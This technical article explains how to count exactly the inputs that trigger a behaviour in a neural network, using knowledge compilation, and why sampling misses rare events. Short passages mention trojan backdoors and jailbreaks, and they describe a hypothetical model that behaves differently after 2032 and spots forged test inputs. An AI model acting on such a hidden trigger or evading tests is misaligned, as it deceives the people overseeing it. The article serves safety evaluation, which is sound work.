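# Exact counting of the inputs that trigger a behaviour in a neural network

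## What is being counted, and why is sampling not enough?

Exact counting finds, without sampling, how many of a neural network's possible inputs produce a given behaviour. A neural network is a function that combines many simple arithmetic units, and training adjusts their numerical weights to fit examples. Training and testing cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and a network that does well on those may still behave quite differently on a few others. If every input is a string of a fixed number of bits, there are finitely many inputs, so the number of these exceptions is also finite. The methods for computing the exact number of exceptions come from formal verification, which proves properties of programs and circuits, and from knowledge compilation, which rewrites logical formulas in forms that are easier to query.

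### The trigger set, the count and the rate

Suppose a network reads n bits, and a definite test can recognise a behaviour in its output. The network followed by the test is a function that maps each n-bit string to 1 if the behaviour occurs and to 0 if it does not. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, likewise define a model as a Boolean function from {0,1}ⁿ to {0,1}. The trigger set is the set of inputs that the function maps to 1, and the count is the number of inputs in it.

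The rate is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution lies in the trigger set. Under the uniform distribution, all 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely, so the rate is the count divided by 2ⁿ. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) also interpret the count this way in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*. For any other distribution, the rate is a weighted count, which is the sum of the probabilities of the inputs in the trigger set.

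A rate is meaningful only for a given input distribution, because changing the distribution can change the rate without changing the trigger set or the count. For example, suppose a network reads 30 bits and raises an alarm only when all 30 equal 1. The trigger set has one member, so the count is 1 and the uniform rate is 1/2³⁰, or about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If each bit instead equals 1 with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the trigger set and the count don't change, but the rate rises to 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent.

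Many systems also use random numbers, so a chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center (an AI safety research organisation), Hilton (2025) suggested treating the random bits as extra inputs alongside the prompt. The system is then deterministic, and its trigger set consists of pairs of a prompt and a random string.

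### Threshold neurons, ReLU units and binarized networks

A threshold neuron, or perceptron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The 30-bit alarm is a single threshold neuron with every weight equal to 1 and a threshold of 30. Lowering the threshold to 29 raises the count from 1 to 31, because any one bit may now be 0, and lowering it to 28 raises the count to 466.

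A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes the same kind of weighted sum, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Barceló and colleagues study networks with ReLUs in the inner layers and a threshold neuron at the end. The values inside such a network can take many rational values, but the network still maps n bits to one bit, so its trigger set is as well defined as a single neuron's.

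In a binarized neural network (BNN), the weights and activations are all +1 or −1, apart from a few real-valued parameters in normalisation layers. The product of a weight and an input is +1 if the two agree and −1 if they differ, so each unit checks whether enough of its inputs agree with its weights. Engineers use BNNs in embedded devices because they need little memory and run fast. BNNs also suit counting because every value passed from one layer to the next is a bit, so the whole network can be written as a logical formula.

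### Whether, how many, how likely

Early work on verifying neural networks mostly checked whether any input violates a given property, which is the right question when even one violation is unacceptable. Baluta and colleagues argue that it is often the wrong question for trained networks, because training is a random process and designers usually claim only that a property holds with high probability. At least one violation is then expected, so the important question is how many there are.

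Exact counting has applications in security. One is measuring robustness, by counting how many inputs the network misclassifies among all those that differ from a given image in at most k bits. A 100-bit input has about 75 million variants that differ from it in exactly five bits, so checking them one at a time becomes impractical as k grows. Another application concerns trojan attacks, in which an attacker trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. The pattern rarely works every time, and the count of inputs on which it works measures how well the attack succeeded.

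Even in ordinary logic, checking whether a formula has a solution is a different problem from counting its solutions. Computer scientists call the first problem SAT and the second #SAT, or model counting. Zhang, Ge and Ma (2020), in *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints*, use the formula (p or not q) and (q or not p). It can be satisfied, and exactly two assignments of true and false to p and q satisfy it, one with both true and one with both false.

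SAT belongs to the class NP, which holds the yes-or-no problems where a fast check can confirm a proposed solution. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P"), which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1979, holds the corresponding counting problems, where the task is to find how many proposed solutions would pass the check. A #P-complete problem is one of the hardest in that class, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all the others, and #SAT is the standard example. Nobody knows an algorithm for a #P-complete problem whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and few researchers expect one. Knowing the number of solutions also settles whether one exists, but there is no known efficient way to compute that number from the ability to test whether a solution exists.

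Counting the inputs that trigger a behaviour can be much harder than deciding whether one exists, even for a single threshold neuron with arbitrary rational weights. To decide whether any input makes the neuron output 1, it is enough to set every bit with a positive weight to 1 and every other bit to 0, which gives the largest possible sum, and compare that sum with the threshold. Counting all such inputs requires counting the subsets of the weights whose sum is large enough, a problem that Barceló and colleagues record as #P-complete. Adding layers makes deciding existence hard too. For their ReLU networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether some setting of the free bits changes the output.

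Exact counting is hard for BNNs too. Baluta and colleagues show how to turn any SAT formula into a BNN and a property such that the number of inputs satisfying the property equals the number of solutions to the formula. A fast exact counter for all BNNs would therefore also be a fast counter for all SAT formulas. Such results concern only the worst case, so exact counting may still be easy for a particular trained network or a whole family of small ones.

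The remaining question is how likely the behaviour is, and answering it requires the input distribution as well as the trigger set. Most people who test a system want this question answered, and they usually answer it by sampling.

### What sampling costs

To estimate a rate by sampling, draw N inputs independently from the distribution, run the network on each, and take the fraction that show the behaviour. This is the plain Monte Carlo method. If the true rate is p, the estimate is right on average and has variance p(1 − p)/N. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, divide the standard deviation by p to get the relative error, √((1 − p)/(Np)), which for small p is very nearly 1/√(Np). Setting this equal to a desired relative error r and solving for N gives

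N ≈ 1/(p r²).

For a rate of 10⁻⁹ and a relative error of 10 percent, N is 10¹¹, which would take more than three years at a thousand inputs a second. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) gives an example with a rate of 10⁻⁶ and an error of 1 percent, which takes 10¹⁰ samples. The product Np in the formula is the expected number of hits, so an error of 10 percent requires about 100 hits. Because r is one standard deviation, getting within 10 percent in 95 percent of runs takes nearly four times as many samples.

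The formula does not depend on the number of input bits or the shape of the trigger set. Beck and Zuev regard this as the method's great strength. It lets sampling work on systems far too large for any exact analysis, and sampling fails only when p is too small.

Testers often see no failures. If failures occur at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in N draws is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/N. So N draws without a failure give a 95 percent upper limit of about 3/N on the rate. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. The article also notes that the rule can overestimate how often such side effects occur. The limit depends only on the size of the trial. A million runs of a network without a failure give a limit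 of 3 × 10⁻⁶ whether the true rate is just under that figure or zero.

Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when p is well below 1/N, the sample fraction is almost always 0, so sampling cannot distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. They took three small language models, of one, two and four layers, and chose tokens (words or pieces of words) that each model ranks first with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ over random inputs. To get reference values for the true rates, they ran each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, for each of eight input distributions. Even with that many inputs, a token with a rate of 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times, which leaves an error of nearly 50 percent in its reference value.

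### Why such small rates matter

The most obvious reason sampling is not enough is the volume of use. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day to ChatGPT. At that volume, a behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶ occurs thousands of times a day. The table shows how often behaviours at several rates would occur at the same volume, and what sampling would need to detect them.

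| Rate | Clean samples needed to put the 95% upper limit at this rate | Samples needed for 10% relative error | Expected cases per day in 2.5 billion messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3 thousand | 100 thousand | 2.5 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 100 million | 2,500 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 100 billion | 2.5 |
| 10⁻¹² | 3 trillion | 100 trillion | one in 400 days |

To rule out a rate above 10⁻⁹, a tester would need more runs that don't trigger the behaviour than the service handles in a day.

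There is some evidence that such rare failures exist. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five language models with safety training. When they took the single answer that each model produces with its randomness switched off, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3 percent. With the randomness on and 10,000 answers per request, the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer rose to 74.0 percent for Llama and 17.9 percent for Olmo. Another model judged the answers, and a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would, on its own, mark about 63 percent of the requests. Olmo's lower figure suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Still, any measured rate or exact count includes whatever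 the test for the behaviour accepts, so for very rare behaviours the test has to make mistakes less often than the behaviour occurs.

The other reason sampling is not enough is that the inputs can change between testing and use. Wu and Hilton study inputs that are very rare in testing because they can become much more common in use, especially when someone chooses them on purpose, as people who write "jailbreak" prompts do. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, add that the shift can happen by accident, and that in vehicles or medical systems one failure may be too many.

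Hilton's talk describes an extreme case, a hypothetical model that checks the current year as part of its computation. It behaves as its developers want when its inputs point to a year before 2032, and does something else entirely from 2032 on. Sampling from today's documents would put the rate of this other behaviour at practically zero. To trigger it deliberately, testers would have to forge documents from 2032 or later, and small inconsistencies in the forgeries could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

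An audience member asked why the probability under the ordinary distribution should be informative if the worry is a change of distribution. Hilton agreed that any form of adversarial training, in which developers search for bad inputs and train against them, faces the same problem. He proposed measuring the rate under a deliberately broad distribution. For example, testers who do not know who will be president in 2032 can randomise the name and other details until some small share of the documents would pass as genuine. That share may be minute, so the proposal only helps if testers can measure rates far too low to estimate by sampling.

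The uniform distribution over all bit strings gives every input some probability, so a rate of exactly zero means that no input triggers the behaviour. A rate above zero is harder to interpret, because the triggers may all be strings that no user would send.

### What an exact count offers

Knowledge of a system's structure can replace an enormous number of samples. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions at once, each with probability 10⁻⁶, and an analysis of the network has shown that they are independent. The catastrophe then has probability 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would need about 10¹⁸ draws to see it once. Sampling each condition separately would take about a million draws per condition, three million in all, to give a rough estimate of the product, with only one expected hit per condition. Estimating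 each of the three probabilities to within 10 percent would take about 300 million draws in total, still a negligible fraction of 10¹⁸. This reduction depends on first establishing that the conditions are independent.

Exact counting needs more structure than sampling does, but it gives a definite number, such as 31, 466 or 0, with no sampling error or confidence level. The amount of computation also doesn't depend on how rare the behaviour is. Even the simplest exact method, which tries every input, has both properties. For the 30-bit alarm, it takes 2³⁰ runs, about 1.07 billion, whether one input triggers the alarm or half a billion do. If only one does, estimating the count by sampling with a 10 percent error would take about 107 billion draws, a hundred times the number of inputs. In general, at that level of accuracy, sampling from the uniform distribution takes more runs than trying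 every input when fewer than 100 inputs trigger the behaviour.

Trying every input stops being possible soon after inputs exceed 30 bits. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible images. To count triggers among that many inputs, one has to rewrite the network in a form that handles huge groups of inputs together, such as a decision diagram or a restricted logical circuit. The computation needed for the count then depends on the size of the rewritten form. Since the problem is #P-hard, we can't expect any rewriting method to keep that form small for every network.

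## How does a compiled representation make counting easy?

A compiled representation computes exactly the same function as the network, but in a form where counting takes only a little arithmetic at each node. Producing that form can be slow. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011; first published in 2002) describes the aim as doing the hard work once so that later questions can be answered quickly. It compares more than a dozen forms by how compact each one is and by which questions can be answered from it in polynomial time. The forms that allow fast counting are decision diagrams, which test input bits one at a time, and certain circuits of logical gates.

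### Decision diagrams

A branching program, or binary decision diagram, is a directed graph without cycles. Each inner node is labelled with one input bit and has two outgoing edges, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. Each input determines a path that starts at the top node (the root) and, at each inner node, follows the edge matching the value of that node's bit, until it reaches one of two end nodes, accept or reject.

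Several edges may lead into the same node, so many different beginnings of an input can share the rest of the program. This sharing makes the form compact. For example, a diagram that accepts 784-bit images with an odd number of black pixels only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. It needs 1,567 inner nodes, although it accepts 2⁷⁸³ images.

A free binary decision diagram (FBDD) is a branching program that tests each bit at most once on any path. An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) is an FBDD that tests the bits in the same order on every path, though a path may skip some of them.

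To count with an FBDD, give the accept node a rate of 1 and the reject node a rate of 0. Then work upwards, and give each node v the average of the rates of its two children, v₀ and v₁:

rate(v) = ½ rate(v₀) + ½ rate(v₁).

A node's rate is the probability that a run starting there ends in accept when each bit is set by a fair coin flip. The root's rate is therefore the fraction of the 2ⁿ inputs that the diagram accepts, and multiplying it by 2ⁿ gives the count. Computing a node's rate takes one average of its two children's rates, no matter how many paths pass through the node.

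The diagram for the 30-bit alarm is a chain of 30 nodes whose 0-edges all lead to reject. Counting therefore takes 30 averages instead of the billion or so runs needed to try every input. If the threshold is 29, the diagram must also record whether a 0 has already occurred. This takes 58 nodes, and the same procedure gives a count of 31.

### A neuron with three inputs

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, use a threshold neuron that outputs 1 when

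1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

If C is 0, either A or B is enough to reach the threshold. If C is 1, the neuron needs both. A diagram that tests A, then B, then C has four inner nodes:

| Node | Edge for 0 leads to | Edge for 1 leads to | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | accept | reject | (1 + 0)/2 = ½ |
| B, after A = 0 | reject | C | (0 + ½)/2 = ¼ |
| B, after A = 1 | C | accept | (½ + 1)/2 = ¾ |
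| A (root) | B, after A = 0 | B, after A = 1 | (¼ + ¾)/2 = ½ |

The root's rate is ½, so the neuron fires on 4 of the 8 inputs. These are 100, 010, 110 and 111, written in the order ABC. Both B nodes lead to the same C node, because once exactly one of A and B is 1, it no longer matters which. When A and B are both 1, the path goes to accept without testing C. Accept's rate of 1 covers both values of C, so skipped bits need no special treatment.

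The averaging rule assumes that the bit at a node is still undecided when a run arrives. Suppose a program tests A, rejects if A is 0, and otherwise tests A again and accepts only if A is 0. No input can reach accept, so the true rate is 0. But the rule gives the second test a rate of ½ and the root a rate of ¼, because it includes a path on which A is both 1 and 0, a kind of path that FBDDs rule out.

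Counting does not require a fixed order of tests, but a fixed order makes diagrams easy to compare. For a given order, every function has a unique smallest OBDD, so two diagrams with that order compute the same function exactly when they reduce to the same smallest OBDD. For FBDDs, the only polynomial-time equivalence test that Darwiche and Marquis know of is randomised.

### Circuits that multiply and add

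A circuit combines input bits through AND, OR and NOT gates, and one gate's output may feed several others. In negation normal form, NOT applies only to the input bits. Shi and colleagues note that any circuit can be converted to this form without more than doubling its size.

A d-DNNF (deterministic decomposable negation normal form) is a circuit of this kind with two further restrictions. "Decomposable" means that the branches of an AND gate share no variables, and "deterministic" means that no input makes two branches of an OR gate true at once. These restrictions make rates easy to compute with elementary probability. Each input bit has a rate of ½, as does its negation. An AND gate's rate is the product of its branches' rates, because the branches depend on separate coin flips. An OR gate's rate is the sum of its branches' rates, because the branches are mutually exclusive.

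A decision diagram is a special case. A node that tests X, with children f₀ and f₁, is the circuit fragment (X and f₁) or (not X and f₀). One branch requires X to be true and the other requires it to be false, so the OR is always deterministic. The ANDs are decomposable exactly when no path tests a bit twice. Multiplying and adding the rates in this fragment gives the averaging rule again.

Shi and colleagues write the three-input neuron as the formula

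[not C and (A or B)] or [C and A and B].

The two main branches require different values of C, so they can't both be true. But "A or B" is not deterministic, because A and B can both be 1. A and B each have a rate of ½, and adding them gives 1 instead of the correct ¾. The whole formula would then appear to have 5 solutions, because the input 110 is counted twice. Replacing "A or B" with "A or (not A and B)" removes the overlap, and the rates become ½ + ¼ = ¾. The first main branch then has a rate of ½ × ¾ = ⅜ and the second a rate of ⅛, which add up to ½, or 4 of 8 inputs.

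The AND rule fails in a similar way if the branches share a variable. In "(A or B) and (A or C)", each branch is true for ¾ of inputs, and multiplying these fractions gives 9/16. That would be 4.5 of the eight inputs, but the true count is 5, because the formula holds for all four inputs with A = 1 and for the one with A = 0 and B = C = 1.

Many descriptions of the algorithm use counts instead of rates. Counts also multiply at AND gates and add at OR gates, but the branches of each OR gate must then contain the same variables, a property called smoothness. In "A or (not A and B)", the first branch has one solution over A alone, and the second has one over A and B. Adding them gives 2, although three settings of A and B make the formula true. Rewriting the first branch as "A and (B or not B)" gives it two solutions and corrects the total. Darwiche and Marquis show that any circuit can be made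 smooth in polynomial time without losing the other two properties. This step is unnecessary with rates, because "B or not B" has a rate of 1.

Counting with a smooth d-DNNF takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows only linearly with the size of the circuit. The numbers can be long, with up to 237 digits for a count over 784 bits, but a computer can still handle them exactly.

A count from a d-DNNF is only correct if the OR gates are deterministic, which is hard to check once the circuit is built. Capelli, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *A canonical generalization of OBDD*, point out that deciding whether a given OR gate in a decomposable circuit is deterministic is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as proving that a formula has no solutions. Users therefore normally rely on the compiler to build the gates correctly. The corresponding check for an FBDD is easy, because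 it only involves looking for a variable tested more than once on a path.

### Branching on several bits at once

A sentential decision diagram (SDD) is a more structured kind of d-DNNF. An SDD node splits the inputs by the values of a group of bits, rather than by the value of one bit as an OBDD node does. Berkholz and Micun (2026), in *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits*, give a formal definition based on a variable tree, or vtree, which is a binary tree with one input variable at each leaf. The vtree has the same role in an SDD as the variable order has in an OBDD.

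At each branching point of the vtree, some variables Y lie on the left and others, Z, lie on the right. The corresponding SDD node has conditions f₁, …, f_k on Y, and exactly one of them holds for any setting of Y. Each condition fᵢ comes with a function gᵢ of Z, which decides the output when fᵢ holds. The conditions and the functions are themselves SDDs on smaller parts of the tree. The rate of the node is

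rate(f₁) rate(g₁) + … + rate(f_k) rate(g_k).

Exactly one of the conditions holds, so their rates add up to 1 and the result is a weighted average. For the three-input neuron, we can put A and B on the left and C on the right. Both A and B are 1 with probability ¼, and the neuron then always fires. Exactly one of them is 1 with probability ½, and the neuron then fires half the time. Neither is 1 with probability ¼, and the neuron then never fires. The weighted average is ¼ × 1 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × 0 = ½, as before. If the left side always holds a single variable, the formula becomes the averaging rule for an OBDD.

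SDDs also have polynomial-time algorithms for AND, OR and NOT if the diagrams share a vtree. A compiler can therefore build the SDD of a large circuit gate by gate, although the result may still grow very large over many steps.

### Compact forms without an easy count

Branching programs that may test the same bit repeatedly, and circuits without the d-DNNF restrictions, are often far smaller than the forms above. But every Boolean formula is such a circuit, so a fast counting method for all such circuits would also solve #SAT quickly. No polynomial-time algorithm can even decide whether an unrestricted circuit or branching program accepts at least one input, unless P = NP.

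If a circuit is decomposable (a DNNF), one pass through it is enough to check whether the trigger set is empty. This works because an AND of two satisfiable parts with no shared variables is itself satisfiable, and an OR is satisfiable if any branch is. Decomposability alone doesn't make the set easy to count, because the branches of an OR gate may overlap in complicated ways. Determinism alone doesn't help with either task, since every branching program has it.

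A branching program that tests bits repeatedly can be hard to count even if it is narrow. If a program is ordered, tests each of n bits once and has at most five nodes in each layer (width 5), it has at most 5n inner nodes and the count takes at most 5n averages. But David Barrington proved in 1986 that, if repeated tests are allowed, any circuit of depth d built from NOT and two-input AND and OR gates has an equivalent branching program of width 5 and length at most 4ᵈ.

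His construction treats the five nodes in a layer as five states. Each step reads one bit and rearranges the states in one of two ways, depending on the bit. The program for a function f leaves every state in place if f is 0 and moves all five around a fixed cycle σ if f is 1. The program for another function g does the same with a cycle τ. The program for "f and g" runs the program for f, then the one for g, then a version of f's program that applies σ backwards, and then a version of g's program that applies τ backwards.

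If either function is 0, the remaining moves cancel and every state returns to its place. If both are 1, the combined effect is στσ⁻¹τ⁻¹, which is again a cycle through all five states for suitable choices of σ and τ. Each AND therefore makes the program at most four times as long as the longer of its two parts. NOT adds no length, and OR can be built from AND and NOT.

A formula with m clauses over n variables has a circuit of depth about log₂ m + log₂ n, so the length of its width-5 program is at most a constant times (mn)². Counting the inputs that such programs accept is therefore as hard as #SAT. The construction runs the program for f twice, so it tests the same bits repeatedly, and averaging rates would count many paths that require the same bit to be both 0 and 1.

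### Bits with unequal probabilities

If the bits are independent but not fair, the averaging rule only needs different weights. Suppose the bit tested at node v equals 1 with probability p. Then

rate(v) = (1 − p) rate(v₀) + p rate(v₁).

In a d-DNNF, the bit has a rate of p and its negation a rate of 1 − p, and the gates work as before. For example, let A, B and C in the three-input neuron equal 1 with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The C node then has a rate of 0.8, and the two B nodes have rates of 0.4 (after A = 0) and 0.9 (after A = 1), so the root has a rate of 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.85.

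Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization*, describe a more general way to see why this works. Every function of n bits matches exactly one polynomial in which no variable has a power higher than 1. For the neuron, this polynomial is

A + B − AB − AC − BC + 2ABC.

Since the bits are independent, the average value of a product such as ABC is the product of the three averages. Substituting each bit's probability into the polynomial therefore gives the rate. The rate is ½ when every probability is ½, and 0.85 when the probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Such a polynomial can have 2ⁿ terms when written out in full, but a d-DNNF gives a short procedure for evaluating it without doing so.

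The method relies on the input bits being independent. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, so how often each pixel is black is not enough to determine how often photographs trigger the behaviour. If a known circuit generates the inputs from independent random bits, one can compile the generator and the network together, but the compiled form of the combined function may be much larger.

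### Other uses of the same form

The same calculation counts with some inputs fixed if each fixed bit is given a probability of 0 or 1. Fixing C = 1 in the neuron changes the root's rate to ¼, so the neuron fires on one of the four remaining inputs. Fixing C = 0 gives ¾, or three of the four. Barceló and colleagues study this kind of count as a way to explain a model's decisions, since it shows how likely an outcome is given part of the input. They find that it takes polynomial time for FBDDs, whereas it is #P-complete for a single threshold neuron. A neuron's weights can therefore be much shorter than any representation of the neuron that makes counting easy.

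Fixed-input counts also show what the triggers have in common. Three of the neuron's four triggers have A = 1, so dividing the count with A fixed at 1 by the total count gives 3/4. Repeating this for each bit gives the marginals, which are the probabilities that each bit equals 1 in a randomly chosen trigger.

With a compiled form, one can also draw triggers uniformly at random, even if they are far too rare to find by ordinary sampling. Each draw starts at the root and follows edges chosen with probability proportional to the rate of the node they lead to. In the neuron's diagram, the two B nodes have rates of ¼ and ¾, so A is 1 with probability ¾. After A = 1, the children of the B node have rates of ½ and 1, so B is 1 with probability ⅔. If B is 1, the path ends at accept and C is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The triggers 110 and 111 therefore each come up with probability ¾ × ⅔ × ½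 = ¼, and so do the other two. Every draw is a trigger, however small the trigger set. In a d-DNNF, one chooses a branch at each OR gate in the same way and samples every branch of an AND gate separately.

Broadrick and colleagues also show how to split the count by the number of 1s in the input. In a decision diagram, one replaces each node's rate with a polynomial in a symbol t and multiplies by t whenever a path takes a 1-edge. A skipped bit contributes a factor of 1 + t, since it may be 0 or 1. The polynomial at the neuron's root is then 2t + t² + t³, so two triggers contain a single 1, one contains two and one contains three. To measure robustness, one can multiply by t for each bit that differs from a given image instead of for each 1. If the triggers are misclassified images, the coefficients then give the number of misclassified images at each distance from the original.

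### Which forms are more compact

Darwiche and Marquis call one form at least as succinct as another if any function written in the second can be written in the first with at most a polynomial increase in size. From least to most succinct, the forms are an explicit list of all the triggers, OBDDs, FBDDs, d-DNNFs and DNNFs. Each is strictly more succinct than the one before, although the proof for the last step, from d-DNNFs to DNNFs, assumes that certain complexity classes differ, as most researchers expect. Darwiche and Marquis advise choosing the most succinct form that allows the operations one needs. Among the forms they studied, that makes d-DNNF the natural choice if the only aim is to count.

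The table shows which questions have a polynomial-time algorithm for each form. "No" means that none exists unless P = NP.

| Form | Does any input trigger it? | How many do? | Do two of them compute the same function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBDD | yes | yes | yes |
| SDD | yes | yes | yes, with the same vtree |
| FBDD | yes | yes | unknown |
| d-DNNF | yes | yes | unknown |
| DNNF | yes | no | no |
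| Unrestricted branching program or circuit | no | no | no |

OBDDs are a special case of SDDs, and SDDs can be exponentially smaller. A standard example is the hidden weighted bit function, which outputs bit number S of its input, where S is the number of 1s in the input. Every OBDD for this function is exponentially large, but it has an SDD whose size grows as the cube of the number of input bits. A d-DNNF can represent the function with a separate OR branch for each possible S, which is true when the input has exactly S ones and bit S is one of them. The branches never overlap because each input has only one total, and each branch needs only a small diagram.

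Capelli and colleagues introduced the tree decision diagram (TDD), a form between OBDDs and SDDs. Like an SDD, it follows a vtree, but for a given vtree it has a unique smallest version, which an algorithm can find in polynomial time. SDDs also have a standard version, but it can be exponentially larger than the smallest one. For some families of formulas, TDDs grow only polynomially while every OBDD grows at least as fast as n^(c log n), for some constant c. Any TDD has an equivalent SDD of at most about the square of its size, whereas TDDs for the hidden weighted bit function are exponentially large. These results are theoretical, and Capelli and colleagues leave building a compiler and comparing it with existing ones to future work.

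In a structured d-DNNF, every AND gate divides its variables according to one vtree. Berkholz and Micun report a recent proof that these circuits can be strictly more succinct than SDDs. However, the circuits don't support fast OR and NOT operations.

de Colnet, Szeider and Zhang (2025), in *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF*, extended the range of problems known to have manageable d-DNNFs. Earlier results covered sets of clauses, and theirs also cover parity conditions and conditions such as "at least three of these bits are 1". The size stays under control if the graph that links each condition to its variables is close to a tree, but the running time is exponential in how far it departs from one, with large constants in the exponent.

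Some functions are easy to count even though, under standard assumptions, they have no small d-DNNF. Broadrick and colleagues construct one from a system of parity equations, each of which requires the sum of a few bits to be odd. Gaussian elimination shows whether the equations are consistent and how many are independent. If they are consistent, each independent equation halves the number of solutions. A small d-DNNF would also make it easy to count the solutions with each number of 1s, but Broadrick and colleagues prove that this is #P-hard for this system.

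By the same argument, if we knew such a function's rates at enough different values of p, where each bit is set to 1 with probability p, we could recover the split by number of 1s. Computing those rates must therefore be hard too, even though computing the uniform rate is easy. Broadrick and colleagues also prove a converse, in a model of computation with exact real arithmetic. If a fast algorithm can evaluate a function's polynomial at every point, then the polynomial has a small circuit of additions and multiplications.

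## How is a network turned into such a representation?

Compilation usually starts with a single threshold neuron, which is easy to compile because its output depends on one weighted sum. Compiling a whole network requires combining many such neurons, and researchers have developed several ways to do this.

### One neuron and its running total

An OBDD for a threshold neuron can read the input bits in a fixed order and keep a running total of the weights of the bits that equal 1. If two settings of the first k bits give the same total, the neuron's output is the same for both whenever the remaining bits match. Each level of the diagram therefore needs at most one node for each possible total.

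If the weights are integers whose absolute values add up to W, every running total lies between the sum of the negative weights and the sum of the positive ones, so it has at most W + 1 possible values. With n bits, the diagram has at most n(W + 1) nodes, or O(nW). The construction fills in a table with a row for each bit and a column for each total. In the row for bit i, the node for total s has a 0-edge to total s in the next row and a 1-edge to total s + wᵢ. After the last row, totals that reach the threshold lead to accept and the others lead to reject. Each cell takes constant time to fill, so the construction also takes O(nW) time. Shi and colleagues describe an equivalent table that tracks how much of the threshold remains.

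The three-input neuron from the previous section fires when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52. Multiplying by 10 and dropping the remaining decimals gives 11A + 9B − 10C ≥ 5, which happens to define the same function. After A and B, the total is 0, 9, 11 or 20. From 0 the neuron can no longer fire, and from 20 it always fires. From 9 or 11 it fires exactly when C is 0, so the nodes for these two totals can merge, which gives the four-node diagram from before. Tracking the exact total is enough to determine the output, but it often separates cases that behave alike.

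Real-valued weights need rounding before this method applies. Rounding can change the function, so the count is exact only for the rounded neuron. For example, if we drop the decimals without multiplying by 10 first, the neuron becomes A − C ≥ 0, which fires on 6 of the 8 inputs instead of 4.

*Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (Tang, Hatano and Takimoto, 2023) keeps p decimal digits by dividing the weights and the bias by the largest absolute value among them, multiplying by 10ᵖ and rounding down. W is then at most n × 10ᵖ, so the limit on the diagram's size is about n² × 10ᵖ and grows tenfold with each extra digit. Some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable, since Shi and colleagues note that compiling a neuron with arbitrary weights is NP-hard.

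Another limit on the number of nodes holds at any weight precision. After i bits there are at most 2ⁱ totals. The remaining n − i bits can add at most 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ different amounts, which divide the totals into at most 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ + 1 intervals. Two totals in the same interval reach the threshold for exactly the same settings of the remaining bits, so they can share a node. The level therefore needs no more nodes than the smaller of 2ⁱ and 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ + 1, which is largest near the middle, at about 2^(n/2). Adding up the levels gives O(2^(n/2)) nodes, a bound that Shi and colleagues take from a 2003 algorithm by Chan and Darwiche. For 256 bits, 2^(n/2) is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, while the running-total table with weights rounded to two digits has at most about 6.6 million nodes.

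The diagram's size also depends on the order in which it tests the bits, and n bits have n! possible orders. Tang and colleagues avoid choosing an order in advance by using boosting, a machine-learning technique that combines many weak predictors into an accurate one. Their algorithm starts from a list of all 2ⁿ inputs and the neuron's output on each. In each round, it adds a layer that tests one bit, chosen for how well it predicts the output on the inputs the diagram has not yet sorted. It then merges nodes that have similar proportions of inputs that make the neuron fire. The algorithm stops when every input reaches the correct end node.

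The diagram's size depends on the neuron's margin ρ. With inputs coded as +1 and −1, ρ is the smallest distance between the weighted sum and the threshold, divided by the sum of the absolute weights. If several sets of weights give the same function, ρ is the largest margin among them. The diagram has O((n²/ρ⁴) ln(1/ρ)) nodes, so it is small when the margin is large. Listing all 2ⁿ inputs is feasible for an image filter that reads nine pixels, which has only 512. The diagrams may test the same bit in several layers, so the averaging rule doesn't apply. Tang and colleagues therefore convert them into circuits and then into an SDD. In their tests on ten small networks, the circuits had fewer gates than those built from Chan and Darwiche's diagrams.

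### Neurons with weights of +1 and −1

The neurons of a BNN need no rounding. If a of the n inputs to a neuron agree with their weights, the weighted sum is a − (n − a) = 2a − n, so the neuron's output depends only on whether enough inputs agree. This condition is a cardinality constraint, which has the form "at least k of these n literals are true". The literal for an input is the input bit itself if the weight is +1 and the bit's negation if the weight is −1.

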